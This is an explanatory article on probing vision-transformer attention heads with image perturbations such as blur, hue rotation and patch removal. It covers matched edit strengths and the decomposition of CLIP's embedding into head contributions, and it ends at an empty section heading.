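# Using Image Augmentation to Probe Attention Heads in Vision Transformers

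## Vision transformers, attention heads and the idea of a perturbation probe

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, adapting the transformer from language processing with as few changes as possible. In each layer, several small units called attention heads move information between patches. A perturbation probe is a way to learn what a particular head represents by making a known change to the image (the perturbation), such as removing its colour, and measuring how the head's activity changes.

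### From image to residual stream

The network cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Every pixel has three colour values, so each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called a token.

Nothing in a token yet records where its patch came from, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to each place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version without position embeddings, which treats the image as an unordered bag of patches. On an ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class, its accuracy was 61.4%, against 64.2% with position embeddings. The gap is only 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that a good deal of classification can rely on what the patches contain, regardless of their arrangement.

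One more token, the CLS token, goes at the front of the sequence, making 197 tokens in all. It corresponds to no patch but gathers information from the whole image, and the classifier at the end of the network takes it as input. A name such as ViT-B/16 gives the model size (B for Base) and the patch width. With its wider patches, ViT-B/32 divides the same image into only 49 patches.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-B. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information across tokens, and an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to what was already there:

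$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the table of all token vectors after layer $\ell$, MSA is multi-head self-attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale before the next part processes it. The running sum $z$ is called the residual stream.

The size of each update relative to the running sum in the stream depends on the token and the depth. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two in a ViT-B/16. In the first half of the network, the CLS token receives relatively small updates and the patch tokens receive large ones. In the second half, this pattern reverses.

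The additive structure makes probe results harder to interpret, because a head in layer 10 reads a sum that includes the output of every earlier head and MLP. If the head's activity changes when the image changes, the cause may lie in that head or far upstream. The choice of read-out point within the layer also matters, and *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) distinguishes eight of them.

### What one head computes

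Write $X = \mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})$ for the normalised tokens entering the attention part of a layer. Head $h$ first multiplies them by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

$$Q_h = XW_Q^h, \qquad K_h = XW_K^h, \qquad V_h = XW_V^h$$

It then compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_h^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

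Finally it takes a weighted sum of the values and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$O_h = A_hV_h, \qquad \mathrm{MSA}(X) = \sum_h O_hW_O^h$$

One token's query and another's key determine how strongly the first token attends to the second. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes each token's weights sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of each query vector, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The value vectors carry the information that passes between tokens, and the output projection $W_O^h$ determines which directions in the residual stream the head writes to. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe this last step as concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by one large matrix, which is equivalent to the sum above.

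ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total, and each head works with vectors of 64 entries. A head's attention pattern, $A_h$, is a table with 197 rows and 197 columns. Any token can draw on any other, whereas in the usual language transformer a token can draw only on earlier ones. Joseph (2024) points out this difference in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* and notes that it makes the direction of information flow harder to read.

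We can therefore measure two things in a head, its attention pattern $A_h$ and its output, and either can change without the other. Suppose an edit turns a red car blue. The query-key products may stay the same, leaving the attention weights unchanged, while the values change and alter the output. A head whose attention pattern does not respond to colour may therefore still carry colour information in its output. Conversely, if two patches have nearly identical values, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the output.

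### The model families

The same architecture can develop quite different heads depending on its training. A supervised ViT learns to predict the category labels of photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder learn together to match each image in a batch with its text.

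DINO needs neither labels nor text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) fed differently cropped and distorted views of an image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. In *DINOv2*, its successor, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a patch-level task, in which the student matches the teacher's output for patches that are masked in the student's input. They also assembled a curated set of 142 million images, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and used that model to train the smaller DINOv2 models.

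In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) by removing 75% of each image's patches at random, running the encoder on the rest, and having a small decoder reconstruct the missing pixels. They discarded the decoder after training.

These model families are still developing, and some of the changes affect what a probe measures. *DINOv3* (2025), whose largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, replaces learned position embeddings with relative position inside the attention computation, so a finding about how DINOv2 heads handle position may not carry over.

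### What attention maps show and leave open

People were looking at attention patterns before they began to perturb images systematically. Dosovitskiy and colleagues included an early analysis of this kind in the original ViT paper. For each head they computed an attention distance, the average distance in the image between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention:

$$d_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{h,ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

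where $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches. Averaging over 128 images, they found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight across most of the image while others kept it close to the starting patch. In the upper half of the network most heads spread it widely.

Later work showed how much this picture depends on training. Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images and confirmed the mixture in low layers for models trained on a private set of 300 million images. When they trained two large models on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), the short-range heads in the low layers did not appear. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six training methods and found that MAE keeps a range of short and long distances in its last layers, whereas supervised, CLIP and DINO models have only long-range heads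 there.

Attention distance also doesn't record direction. In every model they examined, Walmer and colleagues found heads that attend to a neighbour in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly to the left, but the measure gives the same value for left and right. The value also depends on how it is calculated. The public code for *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) drops the CLS token without rescaling the remaining weights, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on CLS gets a short attention distance wherever the rest of the weight goes.

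A more direct approach is to draw the weights over the picture. Caron and colleagues did so for the CLS token in DINO's last layer, and the maps traced the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that thresholded maps scored 45.9 for overlap with the true object regions for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised ViT. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about objects, but much weaker evidence about what any one head responds to, because an object in a photograph tends to differ from its background in colour, texture and sharpness together, and tends to sit in the middle. If the object is always in the centre, a map cannot distinguish a head that responds to objects from one that responds to the centre of the frame. Walmer and colleagues attribute the central blobs in DINO's averaged maps to the way people frame photographs. Nozawa,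 Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, report that the last-layer heads of a DINOv2 model also mostly concentrate near the centre and often resemble one another.

Bright spots in attention maps can also mislead. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traced stray spots in the maps of three popular models to patch tokens with abnormally large vectors. These tokens appear in areas with little information, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes them as attention sinks, tokens that draw excessive attention. A patch of blank sky may therefore receive a large weight for reasons unrelated to what it shows. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that one remedy is to add empty tokens, called registers, which replace the patches as attention sinks.

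Browsing the maps is still a good way to get ideas. Joseph noticed first-layer heads whose weights pick out the corners or the edges of the grid. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes two heads, found by browsing, that seemed to specialise in colour and in brightness. The paper also moves from browsing to probing, where the experimenter sets the feature. It uses artificial images of regular waves, varied in frequency and orientation, to see whether any head groups patches by those features.

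### The probe as a paired comparison

The basic procedure is short. Run the model on an image $x$ and record a head's attention pattern or output. Apply the perturbation $T$, run the same model on $T(x)$, and record the same quantity. Then subtract:

$$\Delta_h(x) = f_h(T(x)) - f_h(x)$$

where $f_h$ is whichever quantity one has chosen. The difference is the head's shift, and researchers usually summarise it over many images. Some studies compute a similarity instead of a difference. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), for example, takes the average cosine similarity between a ViT's attention on a simple synthetic pattern and its attention on the pattern's mirror image. Horizontal stripes are their own left-right mirror image, so they have to score exactly one, which makes them a handy check on the set-up. Software such as the toolkit that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released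 for more than 75 vision and video transformers handles the recording of internal activations.

A collection of maps from unedited photographs lacks this pairing, so it can at best hint at whether a head responds to position or content. Two different photographs differ in countless ways, but $x$ and $T(x)$ differ only by the edit. With the weights fixed and random elements such as dropout switched off, running $x$ twice gives a shift of zero (up to rounding), so any larger shift comes from the edit. If the pattern of Joseph's corner head stays the same when other content fills the corners, the head is responding to position. If the pattern changes, content also plays a part.

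Engineers use many of the same edits in training, where they are called augmentation. They crop, flip or recolour the training images to get a better model, and judge the edit by the finished model's accuracy. He and colleagues found that adding random colour changes to MAE's usual crops lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features from 73.5% to 71.9%, which counts against using them in training. A probe keeps the model's weights fixed and measures how the model responds to the edit, whether or not accuracy falls.

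The two uses interact, though. Caron and colleagues trained DINO on images with random colour changes, blur and partly inverted brightness, rewarding it for producing the same final output despite these changes. CLIP's only training augmentation was random square cropping. If DINO's final CLS token barely moves when an image loses its colour, its training is an obvious possible explanation. But the DINO loss compares only final outputs, so heads in earlier layers can still respond to colour.

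### Four steps from a shift to a function

Getting from a measured shift to a statement about what a head does takes four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The head shifts when the image changes.
2. It shifts because of the attribute the experimenter meant to change, such as hue, and not because of a side effect of the edit.
3. The shift matters to later computation in the network.
4. Processing that attribute is the head's function.

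In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether some heads follow continuous contours from patch to patch. On images of a plain blob against a plain background, they slid one patch of the blob's edge out of line and measured the attention from the neighbouring edge patches to the moved patch. In certain heads this attention peaked when the contour lined up, which shows that misaligning the edge shifts these heads' attention.

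Sliding the patch also changes its pixels, so the peak alone could reflect the patch's contents. Tartaglini and Lepori therefore compared each image with a copy in which they rotated the patch 90 degrees in either direction. The rotated patch has the same pixels and position but breaks the contour. Heads that gave clearly more attention to the unrotated patch were responding to something beyond pixel content and proximity, and continuity is the likely explanation.

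To test whether these heads matter, they ablated the five highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with average values. They then measured how well a small classifier could still tell from two patch tokens whether the patches belonged to the same object. In many of the models, accuracy fell more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

The last claim is the hardest to establish. Tartaglini and Lepori call these units "Gestalt continuity heads", after the principle in Gestalt psychology that people group elements lying on a smooth curve. They also say it is still unclear how much continuity contributes in natural images, where other cues are available. The same heads may also respond to attributes that nobody has varied yet. The experiment most firmly supports the claim that the heads are sensitive to changes in continuity.

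Even a large causal effect leaves this gap. Joseph found a head in layer 11 of a ViT whose output at the CLS token could flip the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie when she replaced it with an activation from another run. She gives it a nickname along the lines of "cat-or-dog head", but lists as an open problem whether it plays the same role in other images containing both animals.

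## Image perturbations and what each one changes

An image edit usually changes more than the attribute it targets. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes hue, but it also erases the outline between a red berry and a green leaf of equal brightness, because both become the same grey. If a head's attention shifts after the edit, it may be responding to the missing colour or to the missing outline. Designing a probe therefore starts with listing everything else the edit changes.

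### Colour, blur and noise

Hue rotation moves every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. Colours that differed before still differ afterwards, so objects keep their outlines. But the usual implementation changes brightness. A half turn takes pure yellow to pure blue, and with the standard weights for converting colour to grey (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green, 0.114 for blue), the brightness drops from 0.89 to 0.11. Large rotations also give objects colours they rarely have, such as blue bananas.

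Adding a constant to every pixel makes an image brighter, but pixel values have a maximum, so faint clouds in a pale sky turn uniformly white. Fading pulls every pixel towards the same grey, which lowers both contrast and saturation but leaves every edge in place.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Researchers mostly use it to remove texture, but it also makes text illegible, softens the edges of objects and mixes colours across those edges. Noise adds a random value to each pixel, which hides faint texture, leaves strong outlines visible and introduces its own grain. Blur reduces the variation within a patch and noise increases it, so a head could easily react to only one of them.

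### Geometry and patch arrangement

A horizontal flip only rearranges existing pixels, but it reverses any writing and can turn an asymmetrical object into an unusual one. Rotating a square image by 30 degrees within its original frame pushes about 15% of the picture out of view and leaves an equal area empty at the corners, which the software has to fill, often with black. The rotated pixels also no longer line up with the pixel grid, so the software interpolates between them, which blurs the image slightly. Rotation by 90 degrees avoids both problems.

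Translation leaves an empty strip along one side of the image, and its effect on a ViT's tokens depends on how the shift lines up with the patch grid. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a shift of 16 pixels moves each patch's contents intact to the neighbouring token. A shift of 8 pixels divides the picture at different places, so every token receives a new combination of pixels. Both shifts move content to other tokens, so a fair comparison has to undo the transformation first, as a later section explains.

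Shuffling patches is meant to destroy an image's arrangement while preserving its local content. When the shuffled squares line up with the model's own patches, each token gets the pixels of some other token, and the false edges that shuffling creates fall between tokens. When they don't line up, as with 16-pixel squares and a DINOv2 model with 14-pixel patches, false edges also appear inside tokens. Rotating a single patch in place, as Tartaglini and Lepori did, changes the direction of every line in it.

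### Adding, removing and redrawing content

Writing "dog" across a photograph of a cat tests whether a head responds to the meaning of a word. The letters also cover part of the cat and add sharp, high-contrast strokes, which could affect a head that doesn't process text. A nonsense word in the same typeface is the obvious control.

Removing a region is harder than adding one, because every pixel must have some value. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Its predictions drifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, so it was evidently treating the black squares as content. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring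 them caused less bias but did not remove all the information, since the researchers could roughly make out the label even in entirely blurred images.

A ViT can also process an image with patches removed entirely, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues added the position embeddings as usual and then discarded the tokens of the removed patches. Their ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction, or switched to a related class, even with large parts of the image gone. Blacking out the pixels in the same ViT caused more bias than discarding the tokens, though less than blacking them out in the ResNet. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends discarding tokens for the same reason. However, discarding tokens complicates a probe of attention patterns, because each token's weights must still sum to one. The weight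 that went to the missing tokens therefore moves to the remaining ones, even if their queries and keys are unchanged.

It helps to remove the same region in two ways that have different side effects. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) used two methods to remove the chest X-ray annotations that a head in layer 8 of a ViT-B/16 attends to. One covered the annotation with an average value, and the other, inpainting, filled the area in from its surroundings. Together, the results suggested that the head responds to the annotation's content rather than its brightness or edge density. A flat patch usually leaves a visible border and inpainting mostly doesn't, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

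Image generators can make semantic edits, such as changing the colour of a shirt, and still produce a plausible photograph, but they can also redraw other parts of the image. *V-SEAM* (2025) compared CLIP's features before and after editing and found an average cosine similarity of 0.69 for diffusion-based redrawing and 0.92 for its own, more targeted edits. The intended edit accounts for some of the difference in features, but the gap between the two scores gives an idea of how much the editing method matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the generator is also a second model that needs checking. Semantic image pairs are still useful for the causal tests described later.

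### Matching the strength of two edits

Suppose a blur moves a head's output twice as far as a hue rotation does. This doesn't yet show that the head is more sensitive to blur, because a lighter blur or a larger rotation might reverse the result. Blur comes in pixels, hue in degrees and noise in standard deviations, so the comparison needs a common scale. The simplest one is total pixel displacement, the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels and colour channels:

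$$D(x, T_s) = \lVert T_s(x) - x \rVert_2$$

Here $s$ is the strength setting of the edit $T$. One can choose settings that give both edits the same $D$, but it is better to vary $s$ and plot the head's shift against $D$ for each edit. The response curves show whether one edit has the larger effect at every value of $D$ or only at some.

Pixel displacement doesn't reliably measure how much a geometric edit changes an image's appearance. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) notes that small shifts, rotations and crops can produce a large displacement between images that look alike. For example, shifting a picket fence sideways by half the picket spacing changes nearly every pixel of the fence.

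Perturbations that change pixels by the same amount can differ in visibility. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) gives the example of a brightening and a lens blur with the same pixel error. On a five-point quality scale, people rated the brightened image 4.4 and the blurred one 1.2. Matching by visibility would pair a mild blur with a heavy brightening and could produce a different ranking. The choice of scale depends on whether the aim is to measure the shift per unit of pixel change or per unit of visible change. If the perceptual scale comes from a vision network, as JLD comes from a small DINOv2 model, using it to probe that same network is partly circular.

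In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied each of nine edits over a range meant to reflect realistic image editing. For each edit, they measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all the resulting versions of an image. Widening the range can enlarge the ball but not shrink it, so a ranking of the edits depends on the chosen ranges. It is safer to compare models under the same edit, and CLIP's ViTs were more robust than its ResNets of similar size under all nine.

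### Response curves for four matched edits

Murphy (2026), in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, applied pixel matching to a ViT-S and combined it with an unusual measure of the shift. Distance between two activations is hard to interpret, since later layers may treat distant activations alike and nearby ones differently. Murphy therefore added noise wherever an attention part, an MLP or the final classifier reads the residual stream, 25 places in all:

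$$z = n(u), \qquad v = n(z + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

In this formula, $u$ is the vector in the residual stream, $n$ subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at read $t$. The network then trained for 25 epochs to reproduce the original model's outputs. A fixed budget limited the total information the network could read, and training determined how to divide that budget among the 25 places.

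Each image now produces a small cloud of possible readings at every place, where it used to produce a point. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two clouds $p$ and $q$ overlap:

$$\mathrm{BC}(p, q) = \int \sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}\;dv$$

It is 1 for identical clouds and 0 for clouds with no overlap, so a low value means that the images are easy to tell apart. Normalisation puts all readings on a sphere, where Murphy approximates each cloud with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The integral then has a closed form,

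$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{C(\kappa)}{C\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{(1+\mu_1^\top\mu_2)/2}\right)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the clouds, $\kappa$ describes how concentrated they are and $C$ is the distribution's normalising constant. Noise from earlier layers would blur the comparison, so both images receive the same noise there, and the result is an average over several draws. This procedure gives a lower bound on the true overlap and may therefore overstate how distinguishable two images are.

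The experiment used 200 images from the ImageNet validation set and four edits: blur, hue rotation, Gaussian noise and fading. Murphy read the CLS token, which starts out identical for every image, so any difference in it must have come through attention. At the MLP of layer 6, for the same pixel displacement, blur was the easiest edit to distinguish from the original and fading the hardest. At the final readout, all four were easier to distinguish, in broadly the same order.

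Murphy gives no reason for the ranking, but matching the perturbations by pixel displacement probably explains part of it. Most of the pixel variation in a photograph comes from large, smooth areas of light and dark rather than fine detail. If fine detail accounts for 10% of the variance, a blur that removes all of it displaces the pixels by $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ standard deviations, the same as lowering the contrast by 32%. A blur is therefore a much more drastic change than a contrast reduction with the same displacement.

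The architecture and training may also contribute. Fading shrinks the variation in every patch by the same factor, and layer normalisation can undo some of this by rescaling the tokens. The fine-tuning used RandAugment, a common set of random image edits that normally includes contrast changes but not Gaussian blur.

Saini and colleagues provide some independent support for the ranking. Their measure is based on what most affects the final output of an unmodified DINOv2 model. On this measure, a brightening scored 0.07 and an equally matched lens blur scored 0.66. For another photograph, a colour change had to be 2.33 times as large as a blur to reach the same score. Their method blurs the colour channels beforehand, however, which may exaggerate that difference.

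The response curves come from the noisy model at a budget of about 3,300 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its behaviour starts to deteriorate noticeably below roughly 10,000 nats, so the original ViT-S may resolve finer differences, perhaps in a different order.

### From the CLS token to single heads

The image experiment didn't examine individual heads, but Murphy measured queries and keys head by head in GPT-2 small, a language model. Using 80 pairs of texts that differed in one noun, Murphy measured how much of the distinguishability at a head's input (measured as $-\log \mathrm{BC}$) survives in its keys. A random projection of the same size preserves about a tenth, and most heads were close to that. Seven heads in the middle layers preserved clearly more. Independent evidence links six of the seven to induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For all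 but one of the seven, the queries and values stayed near the random baseline. The same calculation should be possible for a ViT's heads, but the GPT-2 results don't indicate what the outcome would be.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measured how a graded edit changed the output of a single vision head. The experiment used ViT-Tiny models trained with a penalty on the information each head writes to the residual stream. Under the strongest penalty, only one head stayed active, and the patches it responded to most seemed to belong to repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 images, chose a patch in each and pasted copies of it in 4, 16 and then 64 random places. The head's output at the chosen patch moved further with each increase in the number of copies.

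Pasting 64 patches also overwrites about a third of a 196-patch image, so more repetition means more of the original image is lost. A second head, from a model with a weaker penalty, showed no systematic response to the same edit. Losing a third of the image evidently doesn't shift every head in this way, so repetition more likely explains the first head's response.

### Unmatched edits in CLIP

Many comparisons of edits don't match strength at all. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, applied nine augmentations to 13,312 captioned web images and measured how far each one moved the image embedding of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They conclude that noise has the largest effect. Blur, missing blocks, colour jitter, perspective changes and a combined shift, scaling and rotation follow, while brightness and contrast changes, flips and elastic distortion have the least.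 (One passage of their results puts perspective changes in the last group instead.)

Much of this ranking is uninformative because the edits were applied at very different strengths. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the full range of pixel values. Even the weakest noise changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.34 (root mean square) after clipping, whereas the brightness adjustment could change it by at most 0.2. The elastic distortion was weaker still. If it was implemented in the usual way, it moved each pixel by only about a tenth of a pixel's width, so the image hardly changed. Blur ranked above noise in Murphy's matched comparison, though that used a different model.

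Some of the conclusions are better supported. A flip has no strength setting and usually displaces a great many pixels, yet it barely moved the embedding, so the mismatch in strength between edits makes this finding more credible. The colour jitter changed brightness and contrast by up to 0.2, much like the separate brightness-and-contrast edit, but it also changed hue and saturation. It had a larger effect than that edit, which suggests that CLIP's embedding is sensitive to hue or saturation. Dahal and colleagues also describe blur and missing blocks as colour changes, but neither targets colour, so the results for these edits provide little evidence about CLIP's sensitivity to it.

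### Edits unlike the training images

Noise that strong is also a problem because few photographs look like that. Training doesn't constrain how a network's heads behave on images outside the range it was trained on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the response to such inputs as extrapolation. A head's attention does shift, but the reason may have little to do with the attribute being tested. For instance, a large black rectangle may become an attention sink regardless of which object it covers.

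A response curve helps to detect extrapolation. If the shift already appears at low strengths, where the picture still looks ordinary, and grows steadily, extrapolation is a less likely explanation than if the shift appears suddenly at an extreme setting. One remedy is to include the edit in training. Jain and colleagues retrained their models with half the patches removed at random, which made the ResNet's predictions far more stable but changed little for the ViT with dropped tokens. Retraining is an awkward solution for a study of heads, because the new network's heads may have learned different things from the original's.

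### Edits the model saw in training

Familiar edits carry the opposite risk, that a small shift in the final representation looks like proof that the model disregards the attribute. Nugrahaningsih (2025), in *Evaluasi Invariansi Augmentasi pada CLIP dan DINOv2*, measured the cosine similarity between the final embeddings of original and edited images for 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset:

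| Edit | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| Colour jitter | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| Crop to 80% of the area | 0.969 | 0.888 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.876 | 0.317 |

Nugrahaningsih suggests that DINOv2 hardly reacts to colour jitter because its training included colour changes. CLIP trained with random crops alone, and its embeddings of the original and jittered images are even more similar, but all its embeddings lie much closer together. The variances reported in the same study imply that two different images of the same class have an average similarity of about 0.89 in CLIP and 0.29 in DINOv2. Relative to that spread, the jitter moved CLIP's embeddings about a quarter of the way to another image of the class and DINOv2's only about a twentieth, which fits the explanation.

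Blur moved both models' embeddings about as far as replacing the image with another from the same class. DINO's training recipe, on which DINOv2 builds, also included blur, so training on an edit doesn't guarantee that the edit will cause only a small shift. The blur may have been outside the range of strengths used in training.

Even where the final shift is tiny, individual heads may respond strongly. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so its total shift after $L$ layers is the sum of the changes in everything written to it:

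$$\Delta z_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \Delta o_{\ell,h} + \Delta m_\ell\Big)$$

where $\Delta o_{\ell,h}$ is the change in the projected output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\Delta m_\ell$ the change in the MLP's update. Training for a stable final output pushes the sum towards zero, but the terms can stay large if they cancel. A head may also respond at the patch tokens, and later layers may never pass that information on to the CLS token.

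Saini and colleagues observed a similar effect in DINOv2. They identified the 64 directions, out of 384, in which a change to a patch token after the first layer most affects the final output. A change in a random direction would have, on average, 16.7% of its squared length within those 64. For heavy colour noise the share was 6.4%, compared with 14.3% for JPEG compression with nearly the same pixel error. The colour noise changed the early tokens substantially, but mostly in directions with little influence on the output. These measurements are of whole tokens, so finding out which heads responded would require measuring the heads directly.

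## Measuring how far a head's representation moves

To find out which heads respond to an edit, researchers must choose which quantity to record from each head and how to measure its change. Either choice can alter which heads look most sensitive.

### Attention, queries and keys, output

A head's attention pattern shows where each token gets its information, and the queries and keys help explain a change in that pattern. Suppose the CLS token's attention moves from a bird to a branch when a photograph loses its colour. The CLS token's query, the patches' keys, or both have changed. Recomputing the weights with the original queries and the new keys shows how much of the change the keys account for. Comparing the vectors alone can be misleading, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row. If an edit adds the same vector to every key, all the scores in a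 row change by the same amount and the pattern stays the same.

The head output shows what the head passes on. One can record it before the output projection ($A_hV_h$, 64 numbers per token in ViT-B) or after it ($A_hV_hW_O^h$, 768 numbers). The projected output is usually better because the coordinates of the unprojected one are partly arbitrary. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_V^h$ with $W_V^hM$ and $W_O^h$ with $M^{-1}W_O^h$ leaves the network's function unchanged but can substantially change the distances between unprojected outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same freedom in ordinary layers.

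A head's attention map can be a very poor guide to its output when the head attends to an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model that look the same in an attention map. The first kind has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head that attends to it writes almost nothing. The second has a value vector of normal length, and the head writes nearly the same vector to every token. Setting the sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final patch tokens for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second.

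An edit that moves an attention sink with a near-zero value vector from one patch of sky to another changes the attention pattern drastically but barely changes the head's output. An equally large change in attention raises the output from near zero when the head leaves its sink and attends to an object. One can also split the output shift into a part due to changed attention and a part due to changed values.

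### Splitting CLIP's embedding into head contributions

A head's output shows what the head writes to the residual stream, but not how much of that reaches the end of the network. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) derived a way to measure each head's direct contribution to CLIP's image embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with text embeddings.

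CLIP computes the embedding from the CLS token after the last layer. Leaving out a final normalisation for the moment, $e = z_LP$, where $z_L$ is the final CLS token and $P$ is a learned matrix. Since $z_L$ is the starting token plus all the updates, multiplying each piece by $P$ gives

$$e = z_0P + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h} o_{\ell,h}P + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell P$$

where $o_{\ell,h}$ is again a head's projected output and $m_\ell$ an MLP's update. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so each head term splits again:

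$$o_{\ell,h}P = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,\ell,h}, \qquad c_{i,\ell,h} = \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1,i})\,W_V^{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}P$$

Here $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the weight the CLS token gives to token $i$. A ViT-B/16 has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 of these vectors. Summing over tokens gives a head's contribution, and summing over heads and layers gives a patch's. They all lie in the space CLIP's images and texts share, which is how Gandelsman and colleagues label heads with text.

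The normalisation at the input of each layer causes no difficulty, since it's already inside the formula for $c$. The one before $P$ does, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot z \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat them as constants. The multiplier then becomes part of $P$, and they divide the term in brackets equally among all the $c$ vectors.

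The decomposition is exact for any one image, but a perturbed image has its own $\sigma$. If an edit raises $\sigma$ by 10%, the multiplier shrinks every head's contribution by about 9%, even if the head's output did not change. Using the original image's $\sigma$ for both images avoids this, but the contributions then no longer add up exactly to the perturbed embedding.

When they do add up, each head has a signed share of the embedding's total shift $\Delta e$:

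$$s_{\ell,h} = \frac{\Delta c_{\ell,h}\cdot\Delta e}{\lVert\Delta e\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta c_{\ell,h}$ is the change in the head's contribution. The shares of the heads, the MLPs and the starting token sum to one. A share can be negative or greater than one. For example, if one head's contribution moves by (4, 0), another's moves by (−3, 0), and nothing else changes, the embedding moves by (1, 0) and the two heads' shares are 4 and −3.

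The patch contributions offer some evidence that including the values is worthwhile. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, maps of these contributions classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights. However, the contribution maps also used the name of the object's class, which gave them an advantage.

The decomposition omits all indirect effects. If a head in layer 3 detects edges and a head in layer 11 uses them to recognise a bicycle, the formula attributes the recognition to the layer 11 head. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their averages over ImageNet, and classification accuracy hardly fell. Doing the same for all the MLPs in a ViT-L lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%. But the later layers still received the real outputs of the earlier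 ones, so the experiment doesn't show that early heads are unimportant. For those heads, the output in the residual stream is more informative than the direct contribution.

### Distances between two outputs

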